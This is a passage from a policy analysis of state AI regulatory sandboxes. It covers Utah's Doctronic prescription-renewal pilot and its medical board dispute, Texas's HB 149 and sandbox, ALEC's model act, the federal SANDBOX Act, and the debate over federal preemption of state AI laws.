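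The 97% figure somewhat overstates the system's performance. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, which could only raise the approval rate. A second review of the approved renewals might have raised new doubts. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the AI and the physician could make the same mistake.

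Officials told the licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. The officials have also started an independent evaluation. Both 91% and 97% are below the 98% the state requires of Legion, although Legion's narrower list of drugs may make agreement easier.

About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and the clinicians as posing at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

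Those phases have been slow to arrive. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on November 4 that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request. Headlines about an AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor, such as the one on *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026), describe what the agreement would eventually allow. Ten months after launch, Utah had evidence only about an AI that drafts renewals for a doctor to approve. The first 12 months, counted from signing, had run out in October, so the pilot was presumably running on an extension.

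### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called in a letter for the immediate suspension of the pilot "pending further discussion". Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

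The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division wrote that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the state could cancel it if it missed safety benchmarks. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to review the data and future proposals.

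The reply is convincing about Phase One but contains less about the later phases, which are the reason for having a pilot. The board described how refills ought to work. In its May memorandum, the office pointed out that in practice busy clinics often approve refills in batches with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. But it conceded that medical history matters most in chronic disease, which is the kind of care Doctronic handles.

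The office therefore considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record. It decided against a strict requirement, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why.

One of the office's arguments for the softer rule is weak. The office wrote that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record matters most. But in the same memorandum it gave metformin, statins and a common class of antidepressants, all on the list, as examples of drugs for which lab results or a past diagnosis can change the decision. The office also proposed requiring current lab results for three blood-thinning drugs and removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list. Officials later told the board that one drug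 had come off the list. The board's objection thus led to tighter safeguards, but not to a suspension.

A chatbot that renews prescriptions could help some patients stay on their medicines, but the benefit is easy to exaggerate. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, including cost. The chatbot can't help patients who can't afford the drug or who decide to stop taking it.

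The board's complaint about consultation is harder to answer. The AI office and the licensing division both belong to the Department of Commerce. Their directors replied that the department does not promote any private company, but it had called the agreement a "groundbreaking partnership" in a January press release that quoted both of Doctronic's founders. An independent board is useful when the same department announces a product, exempts it and judges the results. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, has since said that the office formed a joint working group with the board.

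In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also asked the board to push for strong safeguards. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, which leaves most of the oversight to Utah.

### Other pilots

ElizaChat signed with the office before Doctronic did. It makes a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers, as JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains. Another early partner, Dentacor, works in dentistry, and Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026) reports that the office has approved a test of AI for certain dental diagnoses.

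The state expanded the programme in October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The health pilots now extend to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The state has also brought in outside evaluators, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Outside evaluation responds to a weakness of the Doctronic data, in which the company's own doctors did the grading. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that the participants include the companies Nolla and August AI and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health.

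Demand is also much higher than in Arizona, whose sandbox attracted 13 firms in seven years. At one point Utah officials asked the licensing board to help them assess about 40 new proposals. One likely reason is that medical licensing blocks many AI products outright, so an exemption is valuable to the companies that make them.

### From trials to law

Legislators are supposed to learn from Utah's programme what permanent rules to write. The office's first subject, in 2024, was mental-health chatbots. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* reported that the office expected to circulate a draft bill that year. The legislature passed a law on those chatbots, HB 452, in 2025.

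On November 24, 2026, the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft rules on clinical AI for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of system:

- An **assistive** system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but a licensed provider makes the decision.
- A **directive** system follows a pre-approved protocol and acts first, leaving a provider to review the case later.
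- An **integrated autonomous** system makes diagnoses, treats patients or writes prescriptions, and no clinician meaningfully reviews its decisions.

A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider judges each patient's output individually before it reaches the patient and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or letting an output go ahead unless someone objects would not count. Review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time or information would not count either.

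By this definition, Phase One of the Doctronic pilot involves meaningful review as long as the physicians have enough time and information, but Phases Two and Three do not. The draft would allow directive and autonomous systems only under a mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

Liability would depend on whether the doctor or the AI made the decision. Suppose an AI wrongly suggests keeping a patient on a blood thinner, a doctor follows the suggestion, and the patient bleeds. If nothing the system displayed could reasonably have revealed the error, the law would presume that the doctor had met the standard of care. The patient could rebut this presumption by showing that a reasonable doctor would have caught the mistake. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. If a directive or autonomous system had renewed the prescription itself,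 the patient could sue everyone who controlled it, including the developer, for malpractice as if they were health care providers, and could recover the full amount from any one of them.

These rules fit the existing-law approach better than the Colorado law did, since they rely heavily on lawsuits after the fact and specify who would pay. But the presumption could have a drawback, because it would give doctors another reason to defer to AI. They already have a legal reason to go along with its warnings. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, and when an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did.

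The draft also gives successful products no permanent route out of the sandbox. Under the current time limits, a company whose AI had performed well on its own for three years would have to put a clinician back in charge or stop, unless the legislature created such a route. The office has suggested options to the licensing board, including an AI licence modelled on a physician's, with training, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. Companies would still need permission in advance, but any that met the standard could apply.

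Utah is also considering rules for AI developers beyond medicine. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the state as learning as it goes. On September 16, 2026, Banta's newspaper, the Salt Lake Tribune, reported that the governor was calling for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports. HB 286, a transparency bill from the 2026 session with a similar aim, would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for managing serious risks and protecting children. Thierer and Cicero advise states to avoid AI-specific rules of this kind, which impose duties before anyone has shown an injury.

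## Texas and the proposals for other states and Congress

Texas also has an AI sandbox, created by a 2025 law that bans a short list of AI uses. The first version of the bill resembled the Colorado law that free-market groups oppose. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, sponsored both versions, and the groups disagreed about whether the rewrite had gone far enough.

### From impact assessments to intent

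The first version, HB 1709, dates from December 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that weigh heavily in decisions such as who gets a job, loan, housing, insurance or health care. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give business customers a written report on each system's known limits, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, 2024). Businesses using such a system would have had to assess its impact every year and within 90 days of any substantial change. Small businesses were exempt.

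The technology industry called the bill too broad, and it never reached a House committee, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). Capriglione introduced a replacement, HB 149, in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) has no high-risk category and requires no impact assessments. Liability depends mostly on what the developer or user of a system intended. The act prohibits building or using AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The standard is higher for systems that infringe constitutional rights or produce child sexual abuse images, which are illegal under the act only if they were made with the "sole intent" of doing so. Government agencies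 face extra limits, including a ban on social scoring, and must tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and a company that fixes a violation within 60 days of being notified avoids a lawsuit. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not.

The change matters for hiring software that selects white applicants twice as often as equally qualified Black ones. The December draft would probably have made a large employer check for that gap every year. Under HB 149, unequal results alone do not prove intent. A rejected applicant still has her federal claim, but the Texas act does little to help her discover it. The attorney general can demand information under the act after a complaint from a "consumer", but that term excludes anyone acting in an employment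 context, so it is unclear whether a job applicant could file one.

### What the free-market groups wanted

In December 2024, two dozen people from free-market groups signed a letter against the first draft of the Texas AI bill. The letter appears on R Street Institute's website as *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. Thierer signed, as did staff of the Libertas, Pelican and Frontier institutes. The signers asked Texas to apply current law to AI with as few additions as possible, and recommended Utah's framework as an alternative. The draft already contained a sandbox, but Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* called its exemptions "well-intentioned but ultimately insufficient".

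The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF), SPN's affiliate in Austin, did not sign. It had hosted Capriglione on a panel that November, according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development*. The foundation's David Dunmoyer later testified for HB 149, saying it gave companies "clear rules of the road and protection against a litigious hellscape", The Texas Tribune reported.

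The Texas Public Policy Foundation's (TPPF) case for HB 149 conflicts with the usual argument that existing law already covers most of what AI might do. *Houston LLC Chair Dominic Cruciani Testifies in Support of HB 149* promotes a lawyer's testimony that AI development in Texas was "currently the Wild West", which would be untrue if existing law covered that much. TPPF's claim that companies want to know in advance which uses are illegal is more defensible, and a short list of bans does provide that information.

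Americans for Prosperity opposed HB 149 as introduced, though it welcomed the retreat from the first draft. Czerniawski (2025), the group's technology analyst, objected mainly to provisions on political viewpoints, one of which would have barred social media companies from using AI to restrict users for political speech. He argued that this violated the companies' right to free speech, which the Supreme Court had recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The final act leaves those provisions out. It also leaves out consumers' right to appeal against harmful AI decisions and get an explanation of them, which was the provision most likely to reveal a hidden harm. That right was still in the March text reproduced in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025).

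R Street Institute was friendlier, writing that HB 149 "sheds the most heavy-handed elements" of its predecessor. Texas Policy Research, which is separate from TPPF, still wanted legislators to vote no unless they substantially amended the bill. Its *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* cites the state's estimate that the law would cost more than $25 million in its first two years and require about 20 new employees.

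Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital-rights group, liked HB 149's focus on real harms but told The Texas Tribune that citizens needed the right to sue under it. The free-market groups had little reason to support that right, since they worry about litigation as well as regulation. But their broader case relies on injured people going to court, and HB 149 leaves those people to sue under an older law or persuade the attorney general to act.

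### How the Texas sandbox works

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), Chapter 553 of the state's business code, would let a company without an adjuster's licence test an AI that inspects photographs of storm damage and settles insurance claims, work that normally requires one. The company would need approval from the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, and from any agency that normally regulates the work, in this case the Department of Insurance.

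An applicant must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how the company would deal with any harm, and prove compliance with federal AI law. Texas can approve a test for up to 36 months at once, while Utah allows that long only if officials extend the agreement twice. The Texas department can then extend the test for "good cause", and the statute sets no limit on the extension.

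During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for breaking a rule that the programme has waived. The programme cannot waive the act's own bans, so a company that designed its claims software to discriminate by race would still be liable. The protection applies only to action by the state, so a homeowner whose claim the AI wrongly rejected could presumably still sue under ordinary law.

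Every quarter, the company must report on the system's performance, its handling of risks, and feedback from the people it affects. The department decides whether to remove a company, and an agency or the state's new AI council may recommend removal if the company's system poses an undue risk to the public or breaks federal law or a state law that still applies. The department must also report to the legislature each year on the number of participants, the results, and any laws worth changing.

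The statute leaves a lot to officials' judgement. Arizona caps the number of customers and Utah requires a company to show that it can meet its financial obligations, but chapter 553 has neither requirement. It says only that tests take place "on a limited basis". If the adjuster software wrongly rejected thousands of claims, a small company might be unable to pay for the damage, and the homeowners' right to sue would be worth little. The Department of Insurance could refuse approval until the company bought insurance, but the chapter doesn't require it to.

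The sandbox shows little sign of activity so far. In August 2026, the department's director, Tony Sauerhoff, told its board that appointments to the AI council were still pending, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The law requires the department to create the sandbox in consultation with that council, so the vacancies are an obstacle. The article names no company in the programme, though some may have joined, and the department's annual reports should eventually show whether any did.

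Six state agencies had begun work in a different sandbox. A separate law, SB 1964, created it for government bodies that want to develop and test AI systems with outside vendors (Counsel Stack, *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program*, 2025). Those six projects are evidence about how Texas buys and tests its own software, but not about company demand for relief from licensing rules.

### Copying the design

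ALEC, an association of state legislators that writes template statutes, offers a version of Utah's programme to other states. Its *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* would create an AI office and a "learning laboratory", where companies could sign regulatory mitigation agreements. To qualify, a company would have to meet five conditions nearly identical to Utah's. An agreement would last up to 12 months, with one extension of the same length.

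ALEC's model differs from Utah's law in some respects. It would put the office under the attorney general, as Arizona does with its sandbox, and it leaves out the disclosure duties that Utah's 2024 law placed on businesses outside the programme. The act would also expire after one year unless the legislature renewed it for another, so a company admitted in the tenth month could sign an agreement for a test that outlasted the law authorising it. A legislature that wanted useful results would need to keep the act in force for longer.

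The model handles lawsuits well. Participation in the programme would not count for or against a company in a tort claim, so a company sued by an injured customer could not argue in its defence that the state had approved its product. The office would also have to look for both gaps where existing law fails to deal with concrete harm and rules that needlessly block AI.

*State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) combines the act with six other ALEC templates, including one on the right to compute, and uses Utah as its case study. Morabito's evidence is the state's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots, which is a fair example of a sandbox office informing legislation. The law is weaker evidence for exemptions, because the office could have studied chatbots without waiving any rules.

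Ohio's Buckeye Institute wants a sandbox for AI in health care. Hederman (2025), in *Advancing Healthcare Technology*, argues it should be voluntary, protect patients' data, treat new and established firms alike, and run for several years. He also wants Ohio to coordinate its rules with other states so that a product tested in the state could spread more easily.

Hederman does not name an Ohio rule that keeps a useful product off the market. He praises the Cleveland Clinic for using predictive AI, which it did without a sandbox. Several of the fields he lists, such as drug development and medical imaging, are mainly subject to federal rules that Ohio cannot waive. The Utah office started with a specific obstacle when it let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions, and an Ohio proposal would be more persuasive if it also started with one.

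Empey (2025), who handles the Libertas Institute's work in other states, urged a Kansas Senate committee in March 2025 to consider a sandbox, either for particular industries or for all of them. His testimony was not specifically about AI. He said companies could still be sued for harm and that states could recognise each other's tests, which was the change participants in Arizona had most wanted.

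Empey also reported that the 15 states then running sandboxes had attracted about 40 participants in total, an average of fewer than three each. Arizona's 13 firms were a relatively good result by that standard. He noted that many of the programmes were new, and that some businesses learned from sandbox officials that their product was already legal. That advice is useful, but a state could provide it through a helpline.

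Utah and Texas have enacted sandboxes specifically for AI. Arizona, Kentucky and Missouri have universal sandboxes, according to Empey, and an AI company might also use those. Two bills before the Ohio legislature in 2025 would have added another.

### A federal sandbox

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules, which state sandboxes cannot waive. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme. If a federal agency refused to waive one of its rules, the company could appeal, and the office's director could overrule the agency. Waivers could last up to 12 years, according to *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2025).

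Nabil's criticism is notable because he writes for the research arm of the National Taxpayers Union, whose executive vice president signed the coalition letter against the first Texas draft. He supports sandboxes and thinks this one badly designed. In his view, a sandbox exists to teach regulators which rules need changing, whereas the bill defines its purpose mainly as creating jobs and growth. Most of his other objections follow from that:

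- **Expertise.** The White House office does not regulate anything. The Food and Drug Administration knows far more about medical devices, and would learn little from a test that someone else had authorised over its objection.
- **Favouritism.** The bill has no clear criteria for choosing participants, so well-connected firms might get in first and keep their advantage for years.
- **Length.** Most financial sandboxes limit a test to between six months and two years. Nabil would allow one to two years, with small adjustments.
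- **Reform.** Congress would receive annual reports and could vote to make changes permanent, but he considers this too slow and politically difficult.

A supporter of the bill could reply that an agency that wrote a bad rule should not decide whether to waive it. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of appeal, but not for sending the appeal to the president's own staff, since an independent panel could correct an overcautious agency with less risk of favouritism.

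The supporter has a stronger argument about the length of the waiver. A company may not build an expensive product if it must withdraw it after two years, and Utah has already faced the question of what to do when time runs out on a successful test. But changing the rule would solve that problem for everyone, not just for the company that holds a 12-year waiver.

Nabil's objections apply less strongly to Texas, where the sector's regulator must approve each test, but his concerns about long waivers and vague selection criteria apply there almost as much.

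If Congress does not pass the SANDBOX Act before its current term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Should Congress override the states?

A company that operates nationally may care less about sandboxes than about facing 50 sets of AI rules. Congress could replace those rules through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Supporters of permissionless innovation disagree about whether Congress should do so.

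In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) cites an article from that month in which Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier called on Congress to take up preemption. The group opposed the moratorium and warned that it could remove many state protections without replacing them.

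The Texas Public Policy Foundation objected for another reason. Its *State AI policy preemption* (2025) complained that the moratorium would override Texas along with California and Colorado. It asked Congress to spare states whose laws were in line with the Trump administration's AI policy, while still stopping "heavy-handed" ones. In his signing statement for HB 149, attached to the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Abbott told state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if Congress barred states from enforcing AI rules.

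TPPF's position is hard to defend as a principle of federalism. A test based on agreement with the current president would protect Texas under one administration and California under the next. HB 149 overrides every city's rules on AI, so its supporters do not believe in local control as such. Congress could use a more neutral test. For example, it could let states punish harmful uses of AI but bar them from requiring approval before release, which would protect most of HB 149 whoever was president.

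TPPF's position is that of only one SPN affiliate. State think tanks have a practical reason to defend state authority, because they have spent decades building influence in state capitals and would lose some of it if decisions moved to Washington. They also rely on differences between states when they argue that other states should copy Utah's programme. But the affiliates that signed the Texas letter noted, without objection, that Colorado's governor had urged Congress to adopt a federal standard.

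Supporters of preemption reply that AI models are products in interstate commerce. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues that a moratorium on state rules for the design and performance of models is consistent with federalism. A developer usually will not train a separate model for each state, so California's rules on how to build one can affect customers in Texas, who have no vote in California.

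This argument is strong for rules about building models and much weaker for rules about using them. Utah can decide who may renew a prescription in Utah without affecting Ohio. State sandboxes mostly waive rules about use, such as licensing laws, so Congress could preempt state regulation of model design and leave the sandboxes intact. Laws on hiring software are harder to classify, because an employer uses the tool locally but a developer may have to change it for everyone.

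The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill failed later that year, and prominent Republican governors were among its opponents, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

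The order divided conservatives too. Jipping and Malcolm (2025), in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, hoped that the president's approach would respect federalism as a safeguard of liberty. The day after he signed it, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025) argued that overriding state rules was Congress's responsibility. Lawsuits are also a slow way to get a national standard, because each can challenge only one state law.

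*Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), published by R Street Institute in January 2026, urges Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it writes a national framework. The letter says existing laws would continue to apply in the meantime. The time limit makes the proposal more moderate than a ten-year ban, provided that Congress does not keep renewing it. But Congress would have less reason to finish the framework once the state laws were preempted, since the companies pressing for one would already have much of what they wanted.

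The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework. The Washington Legal Foundation expects that any successful bill will require a bipartisan compromise. Democrats will probably want new federal duties for AI companies in return for their votes. The risk for free-market advocates is that such a law would replace 50 sets of state rules, some of them light, with one federal set that companies could not avoid by moving to Texas.
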